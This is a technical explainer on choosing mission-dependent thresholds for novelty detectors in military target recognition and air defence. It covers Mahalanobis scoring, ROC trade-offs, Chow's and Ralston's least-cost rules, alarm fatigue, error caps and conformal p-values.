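# Setting mission-dependent sensitivity thresholds for on-board novelty detectors

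## What a novelty detector's threshold decides

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is software that scores how much an input differs from the detector's training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. On a military platform it would usually run beside other software, such as a classifier that names the vehicles in a camera or radar image. A flag is then a warning that the classifier's answer may be worthless, and the threshold sets how unusual an input must be to trigger that warning.

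Armed forces have published little about novelty detectors in service, and less about thresholds that a unit can change in the field, so the evidence comes largely from radar target recognition, air defence and civilian machine learning. Radar target recognition is the closest of these, because its engineers encountered unfamiliar objects early and built detectors for them under a different name.

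### Why a classifier labels unfamiliar objects

Developers train a classifier on examples from a fixed list of object types. The software compares each new image with every type on the list and returns the closest. The closest type may still be a poor match, and the software doesn't check for this.

For a 2009 doctoral dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, Turnbaugh built a classifier of this kind for ten vehicles, including a Scud missile launcher, a T-72 tank, an American HMMWV and several civilian trucks. In a forced decision, every vehicle gets one of the ten labels, so a self-propelled howitzer, which is not on the list, would be labeled a T-72, a truck, or whichever other vehicle its radar signature most resembled. The older term for such an object in military target recognition is an out-of-library target.

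Attaching a probability to the label does not help much, because many classifiers scale their outputs so that the probabilities of all the listed types add up to 1. If the list has no entry for "none of these", the classifier divides all of the probability among wrong types when the object is unfamiliar.

### Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

Many formulas can produce a novelty score. One long-established choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data in units of the data's own spread:

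r² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements taken from the input, μ is the average of the same measurements over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and which vary together. A higher r² means a more unusual input.

A vehicle type in the training images might average 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, with standard deviations of 0.5 metres in length and 0.1 metres in width. An object 8 metres long and 3.5 metres wide is two standard deviations from the average length, so r² is 2², or 4. An object 7 metres long and 4 metres wide is five standard deviations from the average width, so r² is 25. The second object is far more unusual, even though it is only half a metre from the average and the first is a metre away, because width hardly varies in the training images.

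The covariance matrix also corrects for correlation between features. Suppose errors in estimating range make the measured length and width grow and shrink together, with a correlation of 0.8. An object two standard deviations too long and two too wide then scores about 4.4, while one that is two too long and two too narrow scores 40. Without the correction, both would score 8.

The method is still used on radar images, and *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) includes it among current detectors. Friend, whose work Turnbaugh extended, had earlier applied it to out-of-library targets at AFIT in *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*. AFIT's online repository has a record titled *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar*, probably for the same work, that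 is marked as withdrawn and has no text, but Turnbaugh describes Friend's method step by step.

The method starts with a range profile, the strength of a vehicle's radar echo at each point along the line of sight. It cuts the middle of the profile into ten equal segments and represents the vehicle by the strongest echo in each. Because echoes change a great deal with the angle of view, the version that Turnbaugh ran compares these ten numbers only with training profiles from nearby angles, 47 for each vehicle type. It computes r² for each type from the mean and covariance of those profiles and picks the type with the smallest r².

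Friend then set a separate threshold for each type. He ran the training examples through the classifier, kept the correctly classified ones, and took a quantile of their r² values, in most cases the largest value. A new vehicle was labeled "out-of-library" if its distance from the type the classifier assigned exceeded that type's threshold.

If the threshold is the largest training value, one odd training example can set it for the whole type. Friend also expected new vehicles of a familiar type to score higher than the training examples did. This makes sense because the mean and covariance are computed from the training examples.

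Leap, another AFIT researcher, found that the method caught markedly fewer out-of-library vehicles when it averaged ten radar looks at a vehicle than when it averaged five. Leap's alternative did poorly on the same radar data, which Turnbaugh attributed to the unfamiliar vehicles occupying the same regions of the measurement space as the familiar ones. Turnbaugh's replacements, two small neural networks with a separate detector for each vehicle type, reached total accuracies of about 70% and 81% on a mixture of familiar vehicles and five unfamiliar types. That test assumed that the classifier had already labelled every vehicle correctly before the detector ran, so the figures overstate the accuracy of the whole system. All of this research used recorded data rather than a fielded detector.

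### Missed novelties, nuisance alerts and the ROC curve

When the scores of familiar and novel inputs overlap, any threshold produces two kinds of errors. The detector misses a novelty when it fails to flag a novel input, and it gives a nuisance alert when it flags a familiar input that the AI could have handled. Raising the threshold reduces nuisance alerts but increases missed novelties, and lowering it does the reverse.

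A simple model for quantifying the trade-off assumes that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for novel ones. It also assumes that the AI can handle every familiar input, so each flag on one is a nuisance alert. Real scores don't fit this model exactly. A squared Mahalanobis distance, for instance, is never negative. Developers can rescale scores so that familiar inputs roughly fit the first distribution, but the second is an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected yet.

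| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged (nuisance alerts) | Novel inputs not flagged (missed novelties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a given threshold produces. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) is the set of all operating points one detector can reach. Engineers usually plot the share of familiar inputs flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of novel inputs caught on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but a better curve requires a better detector. For example, if novel inputs averaged 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 1.64 would still flag 5% of familiar inputs but would miss only about 9% of novel ones.

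The curve does not indicate which point is the right one, and the scores seldom do either. The software company Kitware (2024) reports that, for a detector trained only on known object classes, the curve of familiar scores is very flat through the ambiguous zone, with no obvious place to draw a boundary.

The share of a crew's flags that are real also depends on the prior, the share of inputs expected to be novel on a given mission before any are scored. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive and 10 are novel. At a threshold of 1.64, the detector flags about 6 of the 10, along with about 50 familiar inputs, so roughly one flag in nine is a real novelty. If 200 of the 1,000 are novel, the same detector at the same threshold flags about 128 of them and 40 familiar inputs, so about three flags in four are real. Turnbaugh draws the same distinction, between the share of real cases detected and the share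 of detections that are real, for class labels. The share of true tanks labeled "tank" is often called the engineer's measure, and the share of "tank" labels that are correct is the warfighter's.

Military users use "sensitivity setting" to mean how readily the detector flags inputs. Statisticians use "sensitivity" for the share of novel inputs caught, which depends on the inputs as well as the setting. A commander who turns the setting up lowers the threshold, but may be allowed to do so only within a certified range, the settings that testers have examined and approved. How far to turn it depends on the cost ratio, the number of nuisance alerts the commander would accept to avoid one missed novelty.

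### What the threshold does not decide

Many classifiers withhold a label when the probability of the most likely type falls below a confidence cut-off. This cut-off tests for ambiguity between known types, whereas the novelty threshold tests whether an object is far from all of them. Suppose a vehicle lies at an r² of 100 from the tank and 120 from the truck, which is far from both. A standard formula for turning distances into probabilities weights each type by e to the power −r²/2 and scales the weights to add up to 1. It gives this vehicle a probability above 99.99% of being a tank, so the vehicle passes the confidence cut-off, but a novelty threshold would reject it. A second vehicle, at 2.0 from the tank and 2.1 from the truck, is close to both types and has a 51% probability of being a tank. It passes the novelty threshold but fails the confidence cut-off. Turnbaugh therefore uses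 separate labels, "non-declaration" for an object that resembles more than one type and "out-of-library" for one that resembles none.

A radar's clutter filter also has a threshold, but it works earlier in the chain, picking possible objects out of the echoes from ground and vegetation. *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets in High Clutter SAR* (Weatherwax, 2005) describes how the first step of a system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory estimates the statistics of the clutter around each pixel so that a target can stand out against it. A vehicle missed at this stage never reaches the novelty detector, however sensitive the detector's setting.

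Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. In air defence, a weapons control status (hold, tight or free) sets how much identification a crew needs before firing. A novelty flag can contribute to that identification, but orders still determine whether the crew may fire.

A flag also does not mean that the classifier is wrong. A T-72 under an unfamiliar camouflage net may score as highly unusual and still be correctly classified. The more dangerous case is a wrong label with no flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates the operating domain, the conditions for which developers need to assure safety, from the part of it that the model has actually learned. Its example is a traffic-sign reader for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European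 sign is inside it but has too few training examples. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because the settings that gave the best overall score left it out. The paper counts all three as out-of-distribution. The last sign, though, could still score as close to the training data, which contain similar images, and the reader would then mislabel it without a flag.

An unfamiliar vehicle is not necessarily hostile, either. It might be an ally's new truck, an ambulance or a tank with storm damage. Five of Turnbaugh's ten vehicle types are hostile and five are friendly, and an unfamiliar vehicle's distance from the nearest type does not indicate which side it belongs to.

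### What follows a flag

A novelty flag has no effect until designers decide what it triggers. The system could withhold the label, the platform could stop the action that depended on it, or the input could go to an operator. Target recognition has long relied on operators in a similar way, although its cues mark likely targets rather than novelties. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes software that filters out clutter and passes cues to two image analysts and a supervisor, who identify each target and can report to the battlefield commander within five minutes of receiving the data.

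The platform could also switch to a simpler system, such as replacing a learned navigation module with a route the crew planned beforehand. Or it could log the input and continue without any other response. Hodge and colleagues treat logging as part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, because evidence from operations can invalidate that argument. They also want the planned response to each alert, from the immediate action to the later repair, written down before deployment.

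The response to an alert matters for the threshold because it determines how much harm a nuisance alert does. A needless log entry uses some storage, whereas a needless hold while a missile is inbound may lead to the loss of the ship.

### A default threshold in practice

Developers often set the threshold using only the detector's scores on familiar data. The tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* shows test-and-evaluation engineers and other users of DataEval, a library of data-analysis tools, how to do this.

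The tutorial trains six detectors on 10,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and holds out 8 and 9 as the novel inputs. It sets each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, so 5% of the training images would trigger a flag. Two of the detectors measure an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set. The other four use a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar images with larger errors.

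On fresh images of familiar digits, all six detectors behaved roughly as planned and passed between 92.7% and 95.8%. On the novel digits, they caught between 4.8% and 37.0%, and a nearest-neighbour detector did best. In the model with two normal curves, a 95th-percentile threshold sits at 1.64 and catches 64%, more than any of the six caught. When the tutorial replaced the held-back digits with photographs of animals and vehicles, which are easier to detect, every method caught roughly 85% or more.

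These are small demonstration networks trained for three passes through the data, and the tutorial warns that longer training and better designs would change the ranking. It also advises users to adjust the percentile to suit their tolerance for false alarms. Setting the threshold at a percentile of familiar scores controls the false-alarm rate fairly well as long as the familiar inputs stay the same. It does not control the rate of missed novelties, which depends on the detector and the novelty and here ranges from 63% to 95% for the same pair of digits.

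## Setting the threshold from the costs of a miss and a nuisance alert

A 95th-percentile default would give a survey drone and an air-defence battery the same setting, although a detector error has very different consequences for their crews. Statistical decision theory can account for this difference. Given estimates of the costs of a miss and a nuisance alert and of the share of inputs that will be novel, a short formula gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The fullest military examples concern friend-or-foe identification and radar target recognition rather than novelty detectors, but the same formula applies.

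### What an error costs on three missions

Suppose a drone photographs a road network while software counts the vehicles by type. A nuisance alert, raised on an image the software had read correctly, takes an analyst about a minute to check. A missed novelty puts a wrong entry in the count, which might take 20 minutes to correct later. Both times are short, but a miss takes 20 times as long to deal with, so the commander should accept up to 20 nuisance alerts to avoid one miss.

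In a strike near civilians, the classifier might label an unfamiliar water truck as a missile launcher. If the detector fails to flag the truck as unfamiliar, the crew may kill the driver and anyone nearby. A nuisance alert makes the crew look again at a real launcher, which may drive off or fire in the meantime. That is also serious, but many commanders would accept a large number of such delays to avoid one wrong strike.

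In air defence under mass attack, the ratio shifts the other way. If a flag makes the battery hold fire, a nuisance alert on an incoming missile may let it through and kill people. A missed novelty is still dangerous, because the unfamiliar contact might be an airliner or an ally's new drone. With dozens of missiles inbound, though, a commander might accept only five needless holds to avoid one such mistake, and could hardly accept a hundred.

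These ratios are illustrations, not anyone's policy. In practice they rest on a commander's judgement, and rules of engagement already imply some of them.

The cost of a miss is the average cost of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Many missed novelties do no harm, because the classifier happens to name the object correctly or a crew member catches the error. Suppose a commander regards a wrong strike as 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and one missed novelty in ten would end in a wrong strike. The ratio of the cost of a miss to that of a nuisance alert is then 100. Designers can lower this ratio further without changing the detector, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm the label before the crew may fire.

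*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a theoretical preprint on narrow AI systems that hand over tasks they cannot do, recommends this kind of limit. The expected loss from misses is the rate at which dangerous inputs arrive, multiplied by the fraction the detector misses and the loss from each miss. Qian works on the last two factors and avoids relying on the first, because past records are a poor guide to how often rare events happen.

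Correct decisions also have costs. A crew spends the same minute checking a real novelty as it would checking a familiar input, so the cost of a miss is the harm it does minus the cost of handling the flag. *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) presents work for the US Army on a "safety score" that weights correct and incorrect classifications separately. Subject-matter experts supply the weights, and Petty suggests starting from the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system-safety standard. In a hypothetical example, a false positive is rated catastrophic and weighted 0.90, while a false negative is rated critical and weighted 0.09.

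In target recognition, a false positive is a non-target that the software labels a target, so those weights make it ten times as bad as missing a target. Engineers could not copy them into a novelty detector, where a false positive is a nuisance alert, which on most missions is a less serious error than a miss.

### The least-cost rule

Once the detector has scored an input, the software can flag it or let it pass. Let p be the probability that an input with that score is novel. A flag costs C_N, the cost of a nuisance alert, if the input turns out to be familiar, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_N. Letting the input pass costs C_M, the cost of a miss, if it turns out to be novel, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

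p / (1 − p) > C_N / C_M

The software should flag any input with more than a 1% chance of being novel if the cost ratio is 99, or more than about a 17% chance if the ratio is 5.

Nobody observes p directly, but Bayes' theorem splits the odds p / (1 − p) into two parts. One is the prior odds, the novel share of inputs divided by the familiar share. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often novel inputs produce this score than familiar inputs do. Moving the prior odds to the other side gives the rule:

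flag when likelihood ratio > (familiar share / novel share) × (cost of nuisance alert / cost of miss)

This is a form of Chow's reject rule. In papers of 1957 and 1970, Chow asked when a classifier should decline to answer because its best answer was too likely to be wrong, and the same comparison of expected costs works with "novel" in place of "wrong". Qian calls the resulting threshold an economic quantity rather than an engineering constant, and regards a system as badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. Qian's one-sentence version of the rule divides the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a miss. That is correct only if both figures already include how often each error can occur. If they are costs per error, the familiar and novel shares must be included separately, as they are above.

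In the model with two normal curves, where familiar scores average 0 and novel scores average 2, the likelihood ratio at a score s is e^(2s − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, where the curves cross, and increases by a factor of about 7.4 with each further unit. Suppose 1 input in 100 is novel, so familiar inputs are 99 times as common as novel ones. The right-hand side of the rule is then 99 divided by the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 99, it equals 1 and the threshold is 1.0. At a cost ratio of 5, it equals 19.8 and the threshold is 1 + ln(19.8)/2, or about 2.49.

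| Cost ratio | Least-cost threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | Novelties missed | False flags per 10,000 inputs | True flags per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.6% | 69% | 63 | 31 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 42% | 356 | 58 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 1,571 | 84 |
| 990 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 5,545 | 98 |

A threshold of 2.49 misses 69% of novelties but serves the air-defence crew better than a more sensitive one. If each nuisance alert counts as 1 and each miss as 5, the total penalty over 10,000 inputs is about 407 at this threshold, 676 at the default of 1.64, and 1,650 at 1.0. With the detector switched off, the penalty is 500, because all 100 novelties are missed. Both of the more sensitive thresholds are therefore worse than having no detector, and the penalty at 1.0 is more than three times as high.

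At the other end of the table, where the cost ratio is 990, the detector flags more than half of all familiar inputs. A commander in that position might do better to have people check everything. Qian notes that to keep the expected loss steady as the loss from each miss grows, the miss rate has to fall in proportion. Gathering more evidence about each input can achieve this with fairly little extra evidence, because in the standard theory of hypothesis testing the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the loss. A detector with a fixed ROC curve can lower its miss rate only by raising more nuisance alerts.

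#### How the prior and the cost ratio trade off

The threshold depends on the prior odds and the cost ratio only through their product, so a tenfold error in either one moves it by the same amount, 1.15 in this model. If 1 input in 5 is novel instead of 1 in 100, a cost ratio of 5 gives a threshold of 0.89, which flags 19% of familiar inputs and misses 13% of novelties. An air-defence crew that meets many new types of drone at the start of a war should therefore lower its threshold, even though its costs have not changed. At the same prior, a cost ratio of 99 gives a threshold of −0.60, which flags 73% of familiar inputs.

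The rule can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies. At a default threshold set at the 95th percentile, the likelihood ratio is about 3.6. If 1 input in 100 is novel, that threshold is right for a commander who would accept about 27 nuisance alerts to avoid one miss. If 1 in 5 is novel, it is right for a commander who would accept only 1.1. A developer who ships the default therefore sets this trade-off for the crew, probably without realising it.

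The choice of test data can also hide a judgement about how bad each error is. If half of a test set is novel and the testers maximise accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad, they will choose a threshold of 1.0. On a mission where 1 input in 100 is novel, that threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a nuisance alert. A crew that considered the two errors equally bad would need a threshold of 3.30 on that mission, and the detector would miss 90% of novelties.

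Petty objects to the original safety score because it uses counts from a single dataset with a fixed mix of classes. Petty's enhanced version takes the error rates from the test and the expected mix from experts. Petty's slides also present cost curves, a method that Drummond and Holte published in 2006. A cost curve plots a classifier's expected cost over the full range of mission conditions, so a planner can see which conditions give one classifier a lower expected cost than another. Petty uses "operating point" to mean those conditions (the prior and the two costs), not the pair of error rates.

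#### Scores and likelihood ratios

The rule compares likelihood ratios and a detector compares scores, so they agree only if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, as it does in the model. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the likelihood ratio is the best possible score for out-of-distribution detection. Computing it requires the distributions of both novel and familiar inputs, but a squared Mahalanobis distance uses only the familiar data.

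A real score can therefore rank inputs in the wrong order. A network that compresses and rebuilds images might rebuild a blank frame almost perfectly and so give it a very low score, even if the training data contained no blank frames. No threshold could then flag the blank frame without also flagging nearly everything else.

Qian proves more generally that if a detector works from a reduced version of the input, and two groups of inputs look identical in that version, the detector passes the same share of both groups at every threshold. Changing the threshold therefore can't separate the groups, even if one is harmless and the other is deadly. This could happen on a platform where the detector uses only the features the classifier extracts.

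Paplhám and colleagues also distinguish novelty detection from Chow's original problem of withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. The best score for Chow's problem is the expected error of the answer, not the likelihood ratio. When they compared fourteen methods on datasets where several people had labelled each item, the ranking changed with the task. For a commander who mainly fears wrong labels, the best novelty detector may therefore not be the best choice.

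### Ralston's thresholds for air defence

Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, applies the least-cost rule to a military decision in more detail than most later work. The decision is whether to declare an unknown aircraft hostile, not whether an input is novel, and all of the paper's numbers are invented.

Ralston combines four sources of identification, which he calls sensors: an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer (IFF, for "identification, friend or foe"), visual observation, a radar that recognises aircraft types, and a network that shares tracks between units. The query has two possible results and each of the others has three, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, or states.

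For each result, Ralston assumes how often it would occur for a true friend and for a true hostile. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of that piece of evidence. The results that point most strongly to a hostile aircraft are:

| Sensor | Result | Share of hostiles | Share of friends | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF query | No reply | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Visual observation | "Hostile" | 50% | 10% | 5 |
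| Radar recognition | "Hostile" | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Track network | "Hostile" | 20% | 5% | 4 |

If the sensors err independently, as Ralston assumes for simplicity, the likelihood ratios multiply. A hostile aircraft is then 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270 times as likely as a friendly one to produce all four results, and no other combination of results gives stronger evidence.

The system can make five declarations: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. Ralston took them from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system. In general only "hostile" leads straight to an engagement. He gives each declaration a cost for a true friend and another for a true hostile, with the highest cost for calling a friend hostile. The threshold between "hostile" (h) and "unknown-assume enemy" (uae), written here so that both differences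 are positive, is:

T₁ = [p(F) / p(H)] × [c(h|F) − c(uae|F)] / [c(uae|H) − c(h|H)]

Here p(F) and p(H) are the shares of friends and hostiles among the contacts, and c(h|F) is the cost of declaring a friend hostile. The numerator is the extra harm from giving a friend the harsher label, and the denominator is the extra harm from giving a hostile the milder one. The formula is the same as Chow's, with friends in place of familiar inputs and hostiles in place of novel ones.

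When 90% of contacts are friends, Ralston's costs give likelihood-ratio thresholds of 81, 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9. An aircraft counts as "hostile" above 81, "unknown-assume enemy" above 6.3, and so on, down to a friend below 0.9. Only two of the 54 states exceed 81. In both, the aircraft does not answer the query, the observer and the radar identify it as hostile, and the network either does the same or has no identification.

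As a result, the system declares only 13% of true hostiles to be hostile, along with 0.06% of true friends. It labels another 65% of hostiles as "unknown-assume enemy" and about 9% as friends. The system needs very strong evidence to declare a target hostile because the sensors are mediocre, the assumed cost of shooting at a friend is high, and friends outnumber enemies nine to one.

Ralston then raises the share of friends to 99%, as might happen several days into a successful air campaign. The costs stay the same, but friends now outnumber hostiles by 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so the threshold for "hostile" rises from 81 to 891. The strongest available evidence is still 270, so the system never declares any aircraft hostile. Ralston accepts that "never engage" is the appropriate rule under those assumptions. A real commander would presumably take it as a reason to get better sensors or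 to question the costs.

Ralston also tries a more severe threat, in which half the contacts are hostile and the cost of calling a hostile aircraft a friend equals the cost of calling a friend hostile. Many more states then lead to "hostile". The formula for T₁ doesn't contain the cost he raised, so the change in T₁ must come from the prior. If his other costs stay as they were, T₁ falls from 81 to 9, and the system declares about 56% of true hostiles and 1.6% of true friends hostile.

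For a novelty detector, the most useful result is that the thresholds depend only on the costs and the prior, while the ranking of the evidence depends only on how well the sensors perform. When Ralston adds three more invented sensors, the thresholds stay the same but the evidence improves. With half of all hostiles correctly declared hostile, the share of friends declared hostile falls from about 1% to about 0.2%.

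In principle, engineers could measure a detector once and planners could then recalculate its threshold for each mission. Ralston notes that the calculation is needed only once for each set of costs and priors. He expects the prior to come from intelligence work before the battle, and the costs to depend heavily on commanders' judgement, informed by factors such as the payloads of enemy aircraft and the political consequences of shooting down a friendly one.

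The split holds only for thresholds on the likelihood ratio. A novelty detector's threshold is a score, and converting a likelihood ratio into a score requires knowing the detector's performance. A likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a score of 1.0 if novel inputs average 2, but to 1.5 if they average 3. Ralston considered sensor performance the hardest quantity to obtain even for known types of aircraft, and suggested an expert panel as a stopgap. Performance is even harder to obtain for novel inputs, because nobody has a sample of them in advance.

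### When crews discount alerts

The least-cost rule gives every nuisance alert the same weight, but for human operators each additional one probably does more harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the frequent false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a fail-safe approach, in which engineers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the alarms are then false. Operators may come to trust the system less and respond more slowly and to fewer alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

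Experiments differ on how much frequent false alarms reduce compliance with warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sound cues about hazards in moving road scenes. In the first experiment, the warning system's only errors were missed hazards. The second experiment added false alarms, and participants ignored the cues whether the system's reliability was high or low. The paper interprets this as support for the view that frequent false alarms reduce compliance, but the result conflicts with earlier studies in which performance varied with reliability.

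Other driving-simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One even found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. All of this evidence comes from drivers rather than military crews. It gives planners a reason to expect crews to discount alerts, but not an estimate of how much.

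Alerts also take a crew's attention from other work. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a false alert can damage a warning system's credibility and that extra mental workload can worsen performance on other tasks.

A sensitive setting can be counterproductive when the crew's attention is limited. Suppose the crew can properly check 300 flags out of every 10,000 inputs and ignores the rest. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector produces about 1,655 flags, 84 of them real. If the crew checks 300 at random, it finds about 15 novelties. At a threshold of 1.96, the detector produces only 300 flags, so the crew can check them all and finds 52 novelties, more than three times as many. The crew would find the same 52 by sorting the 1,655 flags by score and checking the highest 300.

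If attention fades gradually, planners can account for this by raising the cost of a nuisance alert. Suppose crowding makes each nuisance alert three times as costly as a lone one. The cost ratio falls from 99 to 33, and the least-cost threshold rises from 1.0 to 1.55. False flags drop from 1,571 to about 600 per 10,000 inputs, while the share of missed novelties rises from 16% to 33%. Fewer flags also reduce crowding, so the planner has to revise the cost and repeat the calculation until the figures stop changing.

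A crew's trust in its alerts probably depends more on the share of flags that are real than on the share of novelties the detector flags. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector flags 84% of novelties, but only 5% of its flags are real. At 2.49, it flags 31% of novelties, and 33% of its flags are real. A crew using the more sensitive setting would see about 19 false alerts for every true one. That setting would still be correct under the least-cost rule, because at a cost ratio of 99 even a 1% chance of a novelty justifies a check. If nobody explains this to the crew, they will probably conclude that the detector is broken.

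### Choosing a threshold without stating costs

Commanders may be unwilling to say how many delayed strikes are worth one wrong strike, and any number they give may be little more than a guess. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), on automatic target recognition, similarly describes the costs of mistaking friends for enemies as high but hard to quantify.

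The simplest way around the problem is to cap the rate of one kind of error and minimize the other. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that thresholding the likelihood ratio is the best way to do this. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the same score is therefore optimal whether a planner caps one error or weighs both, and only the threshold changes. Suppose a platform scores 2,000 inputs an hour, nearly all of them familiar, and its crew can tolerate 20 nuisance alerts an hour. This caps the false-alarm rate at 1%, which puts the threshold at 2.33, and the detector misses 63% of novelties.

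The main attraction of a cap is that it needs neither costs nor a prior, but it still implies a cost ratio, which varies with the prior. If 1 input in 100 is novel, the 1% cap corresponds to accepting 7 nuisance alerts to avoid one miss. If 1 in 5 is novel, it corresponds to accepting only about 0.3, and few commanders would knowingly agree to treat one nuisance alert as worse than three misses.

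Ralston also describes a version that caps both errors. The system may declare no more than 1% of friends hostile and no more than 1% of hostiles friendly, and it makes no declaration when the evidence falls between the two resulting thresholds. With his hypothetical sensors, the system gives no answer for a large fraction of contacts. A novelty detector could work similarly, with a human reviewer judging the cases in between.

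#### Optimisation under a warfighter's limits

Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, a doctoral dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, replaced the costs with a longer list of limits. Kim (2008) describes the method in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, a master's thesis from the same institute. Each object belongs to one of three true classes: the target of the day, other hostile vehicles, or friends and neutrals. The system can give an object any of the three labels or decline to declare.

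Calling a friend hostile, or a hostile vehicle friendly, is a critical error, while confusing the two hostile classes is a lesser one. The warfighter sets maximum rates for critical errors, lesser errors and non-declarations. A computer then searches through choices of sensors, methods of combining them, minimum numbers of looks and threshold settings. Among the combinations that meet every limit, it picks the one with the highest rate of correctly declared targets for the time spent. Time counts because extra looks improve accuracy but delay the decision.

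The method sets limits on both the engineer's and the user's measures of performance. Laine calls the engineer's analysis "horizontal" and the user's "vertical", after the two ways of reading a table of true classes against labels, though the directions depend on how the table is drawn. The critical error rate is a user's measure because it is the share of declarations that are critically wrong, so it depends on how many friends and enemies are present. Laine found that performance was sensitive to these priors, the number of looks and the limits themselves. The method avoids explicit costs but still requires an estimate of the prior.

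The 2008 journal article applied the framework to two channels of radar data on ten ground targets and compared two ways of combining the channels, simple logical rules and a neural network. The study tested target recognition on recorded data, so it supports the method but does not show how commanders would choose their limits in the field.

Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, brought the framework closer to novelty detection by including out-of-library targets. The dissertation compared a conventional template-matching classifier with a hidden Markov model, which treats successive looks at an object as a connected sequence. The comparison varied the priors, the correlation between looks, and the error in estimating the object's orientation.

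Albrecht compared the size of each system's feasible region, the share of all possible threshold combinations that meet the warfighter's limits. In some cases, the region covered 25% of the threshold space for the hidden Markov model and 1% for the template matcher. The larger region gave planners far more settings to choose from and made a small error in setting the thresholds less likely to break one of the limits, but it does not mean that the hidden Markov model was 25 times as accurate.

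In the running example, suppose a commander wants the detector to miss no more than 40% of novelties and wants at least one flag in ten to be real. The first requirement means the threshold can be no higher than 1.75. If 1 input in 100 is novel, the second means it must be at least 1.54. The feasible region is therefore any threshold from 1.54 to 1.75.

If the commander wants one flag in five to be real, the threshold must be at least 2.08, and no setting meets both limits. The commander then has to relax one of them or the engineers have to build a better detector, unless the prior is different. For example, if 1 input in 20 is novel, any threshold from 0.91 to 1.75 meets the stricter pair of limits.

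Kim recommends choosing the setting that maximises label accuracy, the share of "enemy" labels that are correct, instead of the one that minimises the cost of errors. Kim's reasons are that costs depend heavily on the decision maker and the situation, and that the lowest-cost setting in a simulated battlespace was usually also the most accurate. The two settings will not coincide in every system. In the running example, label accuracy (the share of flags that are real) keeps rising with the threshold. At 3.0 more than half of the flags are real, but the detector misses 84% of novelties.

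Limits have a similar weakness to caps, but planners can check for it. If 1 input in 100 is novel, the feasible settings between 1.54 and 1.75 correspond to cost ratios from about 34 down to 22. A planner can ask the commander whether catching one more novelty is worth 22 to 34 needless alerts. If the commander would accept 100, the limits are wrong.

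## Why the miss rate cannot be measured in advance

The least-cost rule depends on the scores of novel inputs, which the running example assumes to average 2. The standard detection problem, as Paplhám and colleagues state it, assumes only that the designer has samples of both familiar and novel inputs, without knowing either distribution. A military planner has a large sample of familiar inputs but no sample of the novel inputs the platform will meet on its next mission.

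### What familiar data can fix

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) note that a user can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate from a sample of familiar data, but that trading false alarms off against misses is "not possible without access to OOD data".

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into error guarantees, makes the percentile default exact. Engineers score, for example, 999 familiar inputs that the detector never trained on. For each new input, the software counts how many of the 999 scored at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 1,000 to get a conformal p-value. If the software flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag a familiar input at most 5% of the time. This holds because a familiar input from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so its chance of landing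 in the top 50 is 50 in 1,000.

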